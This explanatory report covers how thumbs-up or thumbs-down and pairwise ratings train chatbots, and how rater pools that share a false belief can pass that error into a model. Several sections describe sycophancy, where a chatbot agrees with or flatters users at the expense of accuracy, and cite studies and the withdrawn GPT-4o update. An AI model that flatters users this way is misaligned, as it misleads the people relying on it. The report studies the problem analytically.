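# Biased rater pools and thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback in the training of chatbots

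## Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as training data

Companies that build chatbots train them partly on ratings. Users may click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer, or paid workers may mark answers good or bad. Each rating carries one bit of information, and training uses many ratings to make some answers more likely and others less likely. Raters seldom have an answer key, so they approve answers that look right to them. When many raters share a false belief, they approve answers that repeat it and reject answers that correct it, and training can pass the error on to everyone who uses the chatbot.

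Suppose a user asks whether antibiotics will cure a cold. One answer correctly says no, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria. Another wrongly says yes, and many raters believe it. A thumbs-up on either answer looks the same in the training data.

### How developers make a chatbot

A chatbot starts out as a large language model, a program that predicts the next word or word fragment of a text. In the first stage, pre-training, developers adjust the model on an enormous body of text until it predicts well. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes the result as a document generator, with whatever biases the documents had. Given a question about antibiotics, it may produce an answer, or three more questions in the style of a health forum. Both T and F occur in the kind of text used for pre-training, so the model can produce either.

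In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example requests with good replies and train the model to predict the replies. People write some of these replies and existing models write others, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which briefly describes how the company updates ChatGPT.

In the last stage of training, the model learns from feedback. It writes answers to a prompt, the developer's system scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the scores derive from people's judgments. OpenAI combines scores from several sources, based on considerations such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Training for a high score can make a model worse in other ways, such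 as by making its text less grammatical. The standard method, as described in *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), therefore adds a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model.

### Rating one answer or comparing two

Binary feedback is a rating with two values, thumbs-up or thumbs-down, for one answer or one conversation. *Bridging the Gap*, a survey of feedback methods by Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, represents it as a function that maps an input and an output to 0 or 1. RLHF more often uses pairwise comparisons, in which the rater sees two answers to the same prompt and says which is better.

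Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, that the answer a rater chooses in a comparison is often not correct in any absolute sense, only preferred to the alternatives shown. A rater who believes that antibiotics cure colds will probably prefer an answer that says so to one that says they don't, but the comparison at least shows the rater the correction. If both answers make the false claim, the same rater picks the clearer one, and the record contains no information about whether the claim is true. A thumbs button usually appears with only one answer, so the rater has to judge it by a personal standard, which includes whatever the rater believes about antibiotics. Fernandes and colleagues also warn that a single score may fail to separate answers of similar quality.

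Developers accept the drawbacks of binary feedback because it is easy to collect. For a comparison, someone has to read two answers to the same prompt, which Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) call labour-intensive in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*. A button collects ratings from people who are already using the product, each on a different question. Few of them leave a rating. On Meta's assistant, about 0.1% of messages received a heart reaction, another one-bit signal, but the number of messages is so large that this still makes a usable dataset.

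Scattered ratings create a technical difficulty. When two answers to the same prompt are compared, the difference in rating must come from the answers, but when a conversation has only one rated answer, a thumbs-down might reflect that answer, an earlier reply or the user's mood. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much training suffers without pairs. They took a public set of comparisons, kept one answer at random from each pair, and labelled it 1 if the original rater had preferred it and 0 if not. They then trained a model on these separated labels and had it pick the better of two answers. Its accuracy was only 3% below that of a model trained in the standard way on intact pairs, and the gap narrowed as the data grew. The result is encouraging for training on thumbs ratings, but every label came from a person who had seen both answers,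 so the experiment could not measure how differently people judge an answer when they see it alone.

### Two routes from a rating to the model

Developers can use binary feedback to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how well raters will receive an answer. Han and colleagues trained theirs on a million examples of conversations with Meta's assistant, each labelled with whether the user had left a heart. They then trained the chatbot using the reward model's estimate of the probability of a heart, alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety. A reward model can score answers that no person has rated, but it also extends the raters' mistakes to those answers. If F has a high approval rate (the share of its ratings that are thumbs-up), the reward model will tend to give high scores to the same claim in wordings that no rater ever saw. Han and colleagues' model is a small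 example of how loosely approval tracks truth. Users often gave hearts to factual answers that they perceived as correct, yet the model trained on those hearts was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones.

The other way is to skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the ratings. The best-known method for comparisons is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). For binary feedback, Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which borrows from the two psychologists' theory of how people weigh gains and losses. KTO needs only a label of desirable or undesirable on each answer, and training makes desirable answers more likely and undesirable ones less likely. Ethayarajh and colleagues split each comparison meant for DPO into two separately labelled answers and found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 billion to 30 billion parameters.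 KTO could also match DPO with up to 90% fewer desirable examples, which is useful when users press one button far more than the other. Jung and colleagues later offered a theoretical explanation for why binary labels work, showing that training a classifier to separate thumbs-up answers from thumbs-down answers also implicitly reduces the quantity that DPO minimises.

A single thumbs-up or thumbs-down is an adequate training signal, at least for learning what raters approve of. But neither route includes a check on whether the raters were right, so a developer who wants one has to add it from another source.

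### From BlenderBot 3 to 2026

In August 2022, before ChatGPT's release, Meta put a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons on each message. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a pop-up that asked for a reason after a thumbs-down. One option, "Nonsensical / Incorrect", covered both gibberish and supposed factual mistakes. A user who believed F and rejected T would have ticked it as well. The team also ran a controlled trial with paid crowdworkers, in which training on good-or-bad labels raised one smaller model's share of good replies from 49.3% to 55.5%. Training instead on feedback about which component of the system had failed raised it to 56.7%.

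The successor, BlenderBot 3x, learned from the public's ratings. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports that 31% of users gave thumbs feedback. Three crowdworkers judged each message in a sample of the rated messages, and the majority decided. The workers judged 89.7% of the liked messages to be good, along with 53.2% of the messages that users had rejected as nonsensical. The percentages are consistent with users pressing carelessly or in bad faith, with workers missing something, or with the two groups wanting different things from a chatbot.

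Later systems combine thumbs ratings with other signals. OpenAI uses thumbs data when it tests a new version on a small number of users. It also added the data as a reward signal in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it soon withdrew because the model had become too eager to please. Meta has been warier with the characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) explains that comparisons by trained annotators supplied the main reward for these characters. The team also built models to predict user reactions, but found the underlying data noisy even after extensive filtering. It ended up using two of these models, one for a thumbs-up and one for whether the user would carry on talking, to select answers for the fine-tuning set. Thumbs ratings therefore aren't used directly as a reward for Meta's characters, but they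 still affect which answers the chatbot learns to imitate.

The larger change since 2022 is that language models now do much of the rating. In Constitutional AI, an early and influential method from Anthropic, a model uses written principles to choose between two candidate answers. Newer methods score an answer against a list of criteria called a rubric. *Rubricon* (2026) describes a typical set-up, in which one language model scored another's answers to 1,204 health prompts against machine-written rubrics, and the scores served as the training reward. Such a set could include a question about antibiotics and colds, and no member of the public would need to rate the answer.

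It is hard to say how far AI-generated data has displaced human raters. Manning, the publisher of the print edition of Lambert's textbook, describes it as increasingly replacing human annotation. But *Who's in Charge?* (2026) treats human feedback as still central to post-training, and Anthropic reports in the system card for its 2026 model Claude Opus 5 that it engages crowd workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Lambert considers the exact balance in the latest models unknown, and companies publish too little to settle it. Human ratings are probably no longer the only source of feedback, but they still have a substantial role.

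Using a machine judge does not remove the problem of biased raters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) models AI feedback by replacing a human's probability of preferring an answer with the judge's, and any bias in the judge can distort what the chatbot learns. *MatrixReward* (2026) similarly warns that chatbots may inherit their judges' systematic biases or come to favour surface features over factuality. A judge that favoured F would act much like a large group of raters who all believed it.

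### Three reasons for the same thumbs-down

A rater may give a true answer a thumbs-down by pressing the wrong icon or misreading a sentence. This is random rating error, a mistake that is independent of other raters' mistakes. Other raters will misrate false answers, and in large numbers such errors tend to cancel out.

A rater may know that antibiotics do not cure colds and still dislike an answer that says so because it is curt. Another rater may like the same answer because it is brief. They differ in taste, and neither is mistaken. The same is true when raters differ in values, for example when one wants a chatbot to give firm medical advice and another wants it to leave the decision to the patient. Much of RLHF exists to handle judgments of this kind. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes preferences as "what we reach for when there is no right answer". Pooling them yields a compromise,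 and people can reasonably disagree about whether it is fair.

The third rater believes that antibiotics cure colds. So do many others in the rater pool, which is all the people whose ratings enter one training set, each counted as often as they rate. This shared false belief pushes the ratings in the same direction each time, so the pool tends to rate the correct answer down.

Ratings from all three raters look the same in the data. Even when developers check whether raters agree, the result is of limited help. Low agreement can come from carelessness or taste, and high agreement can come from a pool that is well informed or one that shares a mistake. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review which found that most major RLHF papers did not report agreement figures in their methods. Real ratings also often have mixed causes. A rater who half-believes F, for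 example, may reject T partly for its content and partly for its tone.

### Sycophancy is a different failure

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the particular user at the expense of accuracy. The same ratings can produce both sycophancy and a learned false belief, since people tend to like answers that match their views. The two are easy to confuse when a chatbot tells a user who believes F that F is true.

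To tell sycophancy from a learned false belief, a tester can ask the chatbot the question about antibiotics three times, once with no opinion attached, once with the remark that antibiotics surely work, and once with the remark that they surely do not. A sycophantic chatbot changes its answer to suit the remark. It may well give the true answer when the user expresses no view, and it will also give that answer to the user who doubts antibiotics. A chatbot that has absorbed the raters' false belief gives the false answer all three times, even to the user who had it right. Sycophancy therefore mostly confirms errors that users already hold, whereas a learned false belief also reaches users who had no opinion or a correct one. A single chatbot can have both faults.

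Sycophancy and false beliefs shared by raters also call for different remedies. Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the answers. Having someone else rate them should weaken the reward for sycophancy, because the new rater has no attachment to the opinion in the prompt. It would do little about a false belief common among raters, such as that antibiotics cure colds, because the new rater comes from the same pool and may well share it.

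## Who rates chatbots and which false beliefs they hold

A company that pays its raters can choose them and find out where they live and what they have studied. Ordinary users decide for themselves whether to press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and outsiders know little about those who do. Raters in either group may hold false beliefs, such as that antibiotics cure colds.

### Paid raters

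Early rater pools were very small. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, on the judgments of roughly 40 contractors. If four of them had shared a false belief and all of them had rated equally often, the belief could have affected a tenth of the ratings on that subject.

Companies seldom disclose who rates answers for their leading chatbots, so the best information comes from public datasets. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), a study of why raters disagree, describes two of them. For HelpSteer2, a dataset from the chip maker Nvidia, the data-labelling company Scale AI recruited roughly 1,000 crowdworkers, who had to speak fluent English and live in the United States. Each rated about 75 examples on average. For MultiPref, a set of pairwise comparisons, 189 fluent English speakers from Prolific, a website that connects researchers with paid participants, labelled about 225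 examples each. *ResponseRank* (2025), which also uses MultiPref, gives the number of raters as 227.

Unusually, MultiPref takes raters' education into account. It had two ordinary crowdworkers and two experts judge every comparison, and required the experts to hold a graduate degree in the relevant subject. Someone with a graduate degree in medicine is much less likely than the average person to think that antibiotics cure colds, but half of MultiPref's labels come from people without that kind of training.

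Developers alter a paid pool again when they discard raters who seem unreliable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data and found that the majority's verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Average ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Judgments of harm depend largely on values, so a flipped verdict does not mean that a factual error was corrected. A consistency check would also do little about a shared false belief, because a rater who is sure that antibiotics cure colds will pass it by giving the same wrong rating every time.

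### Users who press the button

Most answers never receive a rating. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) covers nine weeks of activity by 372 users of Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers. They had about 6,300 conversations, with some 36,000 turns. They rated about 200 of those turns, or 0.6%, and only 2% of conversations included a rating. Users of Meta's assistant give hearts even less often.

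Among public users of BlenderBot 3, 31% gave thumbs feedback. That is a share of users, while the other figures are shares of messages or conversations, which can be much lower. If every user rated one message in 200, then 100% of users would be raters but only 0.5% of messages would have a rating.

A low response rate would do no harm if the people who rate resembled the people who don't. There is little evidence on whether they do, and most of it concerns how often people use chatbots. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. About three-quarters had used the thumbs buttons at least once. Daily users were more likely than others to have done so, though the association was weak. Demographic groups in the sample differed little in the kinds of feedback they gave.

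The sample was far from typical. More than three-quarters of the respondents were under 35, 63% were men, and 41% had used AI or data-science tools before ChatGPT. The researchers recruited on forums for AI enthusiasts and through Prolific, where they screened people for chatbot use and feedback. More than half of those who had used the thumbs buttons said they rated answers at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. The rates in usage logs are far lower, so either people overestimate how often they rate, or the survey attracted people who rate unusually often. ChatGPT's audience has also grown enormously since 2023, and men no longer dominate it. As Cooper and Zafiroglu point out, the number and characteristics of the users who submit feedback are not freely available, so nobody outside OpenAI can check how well the survey describes them.

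*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey about AI chat assistants, offers a rough parallel. Of the 129 people who finished the questionnaire, 81.4% used chatbots daily, compared with 28.7% of the 108 who completed only part of it. Clicking a thumbs button takes much less effort than finishing a long questionnaire, so the gap between people who rate answers and people who don't is probably smaller. Satisfaction with ChatGPT did not differ significantly between full and partial responders, but the comparison included only 20 partial responders and could easily have missed a real difference.

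Frequent users would dominate the ratings even if they were no more likely than others to rate any given chat, because someone who chats every day has about 30 times as many chances to rate as someone who chats once a month.

Strength of feeling probably also affects who rates. *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025) warns that satisfied and dissatisfied users click a feedback button more often than users with a neutral opinion. The paper offers this as a rule of thumb, without measurements, but the claim fits what Han and colleagues saw at Meta. Hearts were more common in conversations where people were bonding with the AI, asking for recommendations or working on personal writing, and users often left one to end a chat on a warm note. A dry, accurate answer about antibiotics may get no reaction from a reader who already knew the facts.

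### When different pools judge the same answers

Researchers can find out how much the choice of raters matters by comparing how different pools judge the same answers. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, did this with MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons of answers from six models. For each comparison, Jha determined which answer the crowdworkers preferred, or whether they called it a tie, and did the same for the experts.

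Each side had only two people, so there was no majority when they disagreed, and the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the comparisons. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. The crowdworkers and the experts gave different labels on 23.6% of these. Usually one side had called a tie, but on 9.2% of the 2,885 the two sides chose opposite winners.

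Jha regards the 9.2% as a minimum, because comparisons on which people agree are probably the easier ones. That may be too confident, since the share of reversals fell to 2.5% when Jha brought back the remaining comparisons and counted every divided pair of raters as a tie. Another rule for divided pairs raised it to 29.8%. A second dataset, MT-Bench, supports the general size of the effect: its creators and a group of recruited experts gave different labels on 30.5% of 246 comparisons and named opposite winners on 8.5%.

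The 9.2% measures how often crowdworkers and experts preferred opposite answers, not how often the crowdworkers were wrong. MultiPref has no answer key, and a crowdworker may like a friendly answer where an expert likes a thorough one. Some of the reversals are presumably chance, since two pairs of experts would also contradict each other sometimes. Still, if the choice of raters can change the winner in one comparison out of eleven, developers have good reason to report whom they hired.

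A developer who looked only at the leaderboard would have missed these differences. Jha ranked the six models by how often they won, first with the crowdworkers' labels and then with the experts', and got the same order. Switching pools typically changed a model's win rate by only about two percentage points. Many reversals cancel out in an average, since a model that loses some comparisons when the pool changes will gain others.

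The order of the models stayed stable partly by luck. Two neighbouring models swap places only if the change of pool moves them, relative to each other, by more than the gap between them. These relative movements had a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. The largest gap on the leaderboard, 11.1 points, was too wide for those two models to swap, but the smallest was 0.8 points, which gave that pair a 38% chance of swapping. When Jha repeatedly resampled the comparisons, at least one model changed position in 28% of the trials.

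A longer leaderboard fits more models into the same range, so the gaps between them are smaller. Assuming even spacing, Jha calculates that changing the rater pool would change the rank of at least one model with a probability of 86% on a leaderboard of ten models and 99.97% on one of twenty. A developer who tests six models and sees no change therefore can't conclude that the choice of raters doesn't matter.

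Training depends on the individual labels as well as the final ranking, because a reward model fits each labelled comparison, including the reversed ones. Jha expects reward models to inherit the differences between pools but did not train any to test this.

Jha also had three language models judge a sample of the MultiPref comparisons. All three agreed more often with the crowdworkers' majority than with the experts', by between 3.7 and 6.9 percentage points. Jha suggests that the models may have learned crowdworkers' preferences from their training data, but could not check this because the origin of that data is unknown. A developer who replaces crowdworkers with a machine judge may therefore not get much closer to expert opinion.

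### Larger and more varied pools

MultiPref draws on a couple of hundred people at most. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to talk to 21 language models and rate the answers. In Britain and the United States, they matched their samples to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere they ran 33 separate national recruitments so that countries with many Prolific workers would not dominate the sample. The pool still skewed White, Western and educated, and everyone in it spoke English. Only 7% used a language model every day, so most participants were very different from the heavy users who probably supply most thumbs ratings.

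The participants' origins affected which models ranked highest. Mistral-7B, from the French company Mistral, ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among those in the United States. Kirk and colleagues also simulated a few people choosing a model for everybody. They repeatedly drew small groups from the American sample, let each group pick its favourite model, and checked how much the whole sample liked the choice. Groups of ten were more likely than groups of a hundred to pick a model that the whole sample rated poorly. Groups of a hundred men did worse than mixed groups of the same size.

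Most of these differences are probably matters of taste and values. The researchers asked participants to spend two of their six conversations on something that reflected their values and two on a controversial topic. Even the most popular model in the American sample was the first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside others.

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) describe HUMAINE, a more recent and much larger evaluation. In it, 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared pairs of models, drawn from a set of 28, in conversations on topics they chose. The researchers weighted the results by age, ethnicity and political affiliation to match census data. Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for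 ethnic groups. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over.

All three researchers work for Prolific, which also supplied the participants and has a commercial interest in showing that careful recruitment matters. They have published the data, so others can check the rankings. A bigger limitation for research on false beliefs is that Petrova and colleagues did not group participants by education. They measured which models people preferred and did not test what those people knew.

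It does show that factual questions come up often when people choose the topic. About 71% of the conversations were requests for information, and health and medicine was the most common subject, at 12.9%. It also gives some reason to doubt that raters can tell a reliable answer from an unreliable one. Participants declared a tie in only 10% of comparisons when naming an overall winner, but in 65% when judging trust, ethics and safety, a category that includes reliability. The models may have been equally reliable, or the participants may have had no way to tell.

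Raters can disagree about what looks like a plain fact without any of them being wrong. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Malaysia's independence, which can be dated to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. The researchers asked 20 Malaysians to accept or reject answers to 107 prompts about locally contentious subjects, with three people judging each prompt. On 79% of the prompts, at least two of the three accepted more than one answer. By contrast, the claim that antibiotics cure colds has no reading that makes it true, so a rater who approves it is mistaken.

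### How common the mistake is

In 2019, the Kaiser Family Foundation polled a representative sample of 1,206 adults in the United States. According to MinnPost's *Half of Americans know antibiotic resistance is a health threat* (2019), 27% said that antibiotics can cure viral infections such as the flu. Another 28% said they didn't know enough to answer, so fewer than half answered correctly.

European figures look worse, partly because of how people report them. EUbusiness' *Use of antibiotics in Europe down, but more needs to be done* (2022) reported that half of Europeans believed antibiotics kill viruses. The European Commission described the same survey more carefully, saying that only half of respondents knew antibiotics don't work against viruses. The other half presumably includes people who were unsure, as in the American poll, so probably fewer than half held the false belief.

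Knowledge has improved slowly. ECDC, the European Union's disease-control agency, reports that 36% of respondents answered the question about viruses correctly in 2009, 40% in 2013 and 43% in 2016. If the 2022 figure of about half is comparable, the share of correct answers has risen by roughly one percentage point a year.

The most recent figures come from France, where Opatowski, Fegueux and Randriamampianina (2025), in *Antibiotic Resistance*, report that two in five adults in 2024 did not know that antibiotics are ineffective against flu. This misconception was more common among people with less education and those from lower socioeconomic backgrounds. More than a quarter of adults wrongly believed that antibiotic resistance means the human body, rather than the bacteria, becomes resistant to the drug. A chatbot that explained resistance correctly would therefore contradict a sizeable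 minority of French adults.

A rater who is convinced that antibiotics cure colds has a reason to reject a chatbot's correct answer, while one who is unsure may approve whichever answer sounds more authoritative. The American survey suggests that these groups are about the same size, so counting everyone who did not answer the question correctly as a believer would roughly double the apparent number of people likely to reject the correct answer.

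### What a representative pool inherits

A representative pool is a rater pool with the same make-up as a stated population, such as all adults in the United States. Such a pool is appealing for questions of taste, because a chatbot that serves the whole public should not follow the preferences of young men in the technology business. On factual questions, however, its raters also share the public's false beliefs.

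If a developer had drawn 1,000 American adults at random in 2019, about 270 of them would have believed that antibiotics cure viral infections. In 95% of such draws, the number would have been between about 242 and 298. With 10,000 people, the expected number is 2,700, give or take about 90. A larger sample brings the share of believers closer to 27%, the share in the population, but does not push it toward zero.

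Making a rater pool more representative can increase the share of raters who hold a false belief. Suppose 40% of a population has a degree, and 20% of graduates and 40% of everyone else hold a false medical belief. The belief is then held by 32% of the population. If graduates make up 70% of the raters, a skew in the same direction as PRISM's, 26% of the raters hold it. Reweighting the ratings to match the population's level of education raises that share to 32%. The reweighted ratings better represent what the public likes, but they are a less accurate guide to medicine.

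A developer can't infer from a pool's demographic balance whether its members are right. Graduates have blind spots of their own, and a skewed pool might be worse informed than the public on other subjects.

### From 40% of users to 60% of ratings

Thumbs ratings from users are even harder to interpret, because the pool includes only those who choose to rate. In an invented example, 1,000 people ask a chatbot whether antibiotics cure colds, and 400 of them believe that they do. If 9% of these believers and 4% of the other 600 people each leave one rating, the developer receives 36 ratings from believers and 24 from everyone else. Believers then make up 40% of the users but 60% of the raters.

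In general, if a share *b* of users hold the belief, and believers and other users leave ratings at rates *r* and *s*, then believers supply a share of the ratings equal to

*br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*s*).

The odds that a user is a believer are 40 to 60, or two to three. Believers are 2.25 times as likely as other users to leave a rating, so the odds that a rating comes from a believer are two-thirds times 2.25, or three to two, which is 60%. Only the ratio between the two response rates matters. With rates of 0.9% and 0.4%, which are closer to those in real usage logs, believers would still supply 60% of the ratings. Waiting for ten times as many users would give a developer more ratings but the same imbalance.

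A ratio below 2.25 can also do damage. If 40% of users hold the belief, believers become a majority of raters when they are more than 1.5 times as likely as others to rate. If only 27% of users held it, as in the American survey, believers would need to be about 2.7 times as likely to rate.

Selection can also work in the opposite direction. If believers rated at 4% and everyone else at 9%, the believers would leave 16 ratings and the others 54. The believers' share of the ratings would fall to 23%, and the pool would be better informed than users as a whole.

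No study described here links users' beliefs to how often they rate answers, so it is unknown whether raters hold more or fewer false beliefs than other people. People who hold a false belief might plausibly rate more often, at least when the chatbot corrects them. Someone who reads that they have been wrong about antibiotics may well be annoyed, while someone who already knew the answer has little reason to react. On the other hand, people who took up ChatGPT early and use it often may be better educated than average, and the French survey found fewer misconceptions among people with more education, so raters may hold fewer false beliefs. Both effects could be present at once, and their balance may differ from one question to the next.

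Weighting the ratings by age or country would correct the imbalance only to the extent that age or country explains it. Among people of the same age in the same country, those who hold a false belief might still rate answers more often than others, and the developer would have no record of who believed what.

Even if people who hold a false belief give 60% of the ratings, that does not necessarily mean 60% of the votes will go against the correct answer. A believer may give the correct answer a thumbs-up because it is clear and polite, or because it has changed their mind.

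## How a rater's belief affects a single rating

Before clicking a button, a rater reads the answer, compares it with what they already believe, may look something up, and reacts to the tone. A false answer can gain an advantage at any of these steps.

### What one click leaves out

A user may give a thumbs-down to a correct answer about antibiotics because they think it is false, or only because they dislike its tone, its length or being told that no pill will help.

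Raters asked to judge "helpfulness" can still apply different standards. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) investigated what affects a single score. They collected 900 texts, most of them written by language models, in response to requests such as summarising a news article or explaining how to do something. One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten kinds of error, and a different group scored its overall quality from 1 to 5. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the quality score. Refusing to answer lowered it most. Factual errors also lowered it, but much less, so a developer who saw only the overall score could easily miss them.

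Raters also have trouble judging one quality of an answer separately from the others. In some trials, Hosking and colleagues showed workers a text that a model had written for a different request. The swap made the text irrelevant but no less accurate, and the instructions told workers to judge facts regardless of the request. Workers still reported more factual errors in the swapped texts. The researchers suspect that people form a quick impression of an answer, which then affects all their later judgments. If so, a correction about antibiotics may seem less true to raters when it is curt.

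### Self-agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the term "self-agreement" for a rater's tendency to favour the answer that matches the rater's own belief. Careful raters do this too. A doctor who rejects a false answer about antibiotics and a patient who rejects a true one are both judging the answer by what they believe.

How strongly raters favor answers that match their own beliefs matters as much as how many raters hold a mistaken belief. For example, people who hold the mistaken belief might supply 60% of the ratings on a question, while 90% of the ratings from everyone else approve the correct answer. If the believers approve the correct answer half the time, its overall approval rate is 66%. If they approve it only 20% of the time, the overall rate falls to 48%.

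None of the experiments described here measured that difference for a factual belief. The closest ones concern people's views of their own conduct and of politics. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being one of the people in a quarrel taken from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had decided against that person. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's conduct. In the third, 800 participants recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had set up either to take their side or not to.

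Participants rated the endorsing replies higher in quality, by 0.64 and 0.90 points on a seven-point scale in the two experiments with imagined quarrels and by 0.46 points in the one with real conflicts. They also trusted the source of these replies more and were more willing to return to it. In one experiment the researchers separately varied the style, making some replies friendly and human-like and others neutral and machine-like. Style had no significant effect on the quality ratings, so warmth alone does not explain the result.

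Participants often described the chatbot that echoed their views as objective, fair or honest. They apparently thought they were rewarding good judgment. A rater who was sure about antibiotics would feel the same way when rewarding a chatbot for agreeing with them.

People still prefer agreement when they can try the alternatives. In a study reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one and a challenging one, then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The sycophantic chatbot was the choice of 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. If they gave it a thumbs-up, they would be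 sincerely reporting that the conversation was pleasant, but a developer might think they were rating the advice.

The habits that keep a chatbot accurate can make users approve of it less. For *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), researchers made four versions of one OpenAI model by changing its hidden instructions. They instructed an "objective" version to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user offered a good reason to change it. They instructed two others to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and gave the fourth, the default version, no special instructions. In an automated test where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the objective version finished with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the default version 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

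Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, each with one of the four versions. On a five-point scale, the objective version averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. It averaged 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the default version. The policy questions have no correct answer and the accuracy test was a separate exercise, so participants were not knowingly choosing falsehood over truth. The researchers could not tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the chatbot expressed it.

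More flattery does not always bring more approval. Neither of Naveed and Fain's sycophantic versions scored significantly higher than the default, which already agreed with users often. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), replies ranged from critical to extremely sycophantic, and participants generally found the supportive but balanced ones warmest. Some participants in *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) distrusted a chatbot that agreed with everything, and one compared it to a "yes man". But a false answer about antibiotics can be sober and polite without flattering anyone, so a rater who shares the error would see no excessive praise to make them suspicious.

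These experiments all concern conduct, opinion and manner, where a chatbot can take someone's side without saying anything false. They make it plausible that people also favour factual answers that match their beliefs, but they do not show how often someone with a false belief about antibiotics would reject a correct answer.

### Deferring to the person who asked

A rater may favour an answer because it agrees with the user, even when the rater disagrees. Agreement can seem like kindness or good service.

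Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this tendency in 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, including which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then estimated how much each feature raised an answer's chance of being preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one.

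The effect was modest. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, so an answer that would otherwise win half the time might win 56% of the time. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chances.

A difficulty with such analyses is that agreeing with a user who is right means giving a correct answer. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore used a language model to judge both how far answers in three datasets agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In Anthropic's dataset, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points, and the rest were ties. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, and 1.5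 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries.

Excluding ties, raters in the first two datasets chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time. Some of this agreement was deserved. When the user made a valid factual claim, the gap was more than 14 points in both datasets.

When the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the results differed across the datasets. The gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 points in Anthropic's data and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Raters therefore do not always reward undue agreement, and how much they do may depend on the instructions, the topics and the choice of raters. The main results include no separate figure for invalid factual claims, such as the mistake about antibiotics.

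These datasets do not record what the raters believed, so researchers cannot use them to distinguish deference from self-agreement. A rater who prefers an answer that endorses a user's error may be deferring to the user or may believe the same thing.

### Trusting a confident tone

A rater with no firm opinion still has to press something, and a confident tone can decide the matter. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave language models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers looked for errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a smaller set themselves to estimate the true error rates. After setting aside refusals, they compared the share of answers in which each group found a factual error:

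| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Default | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

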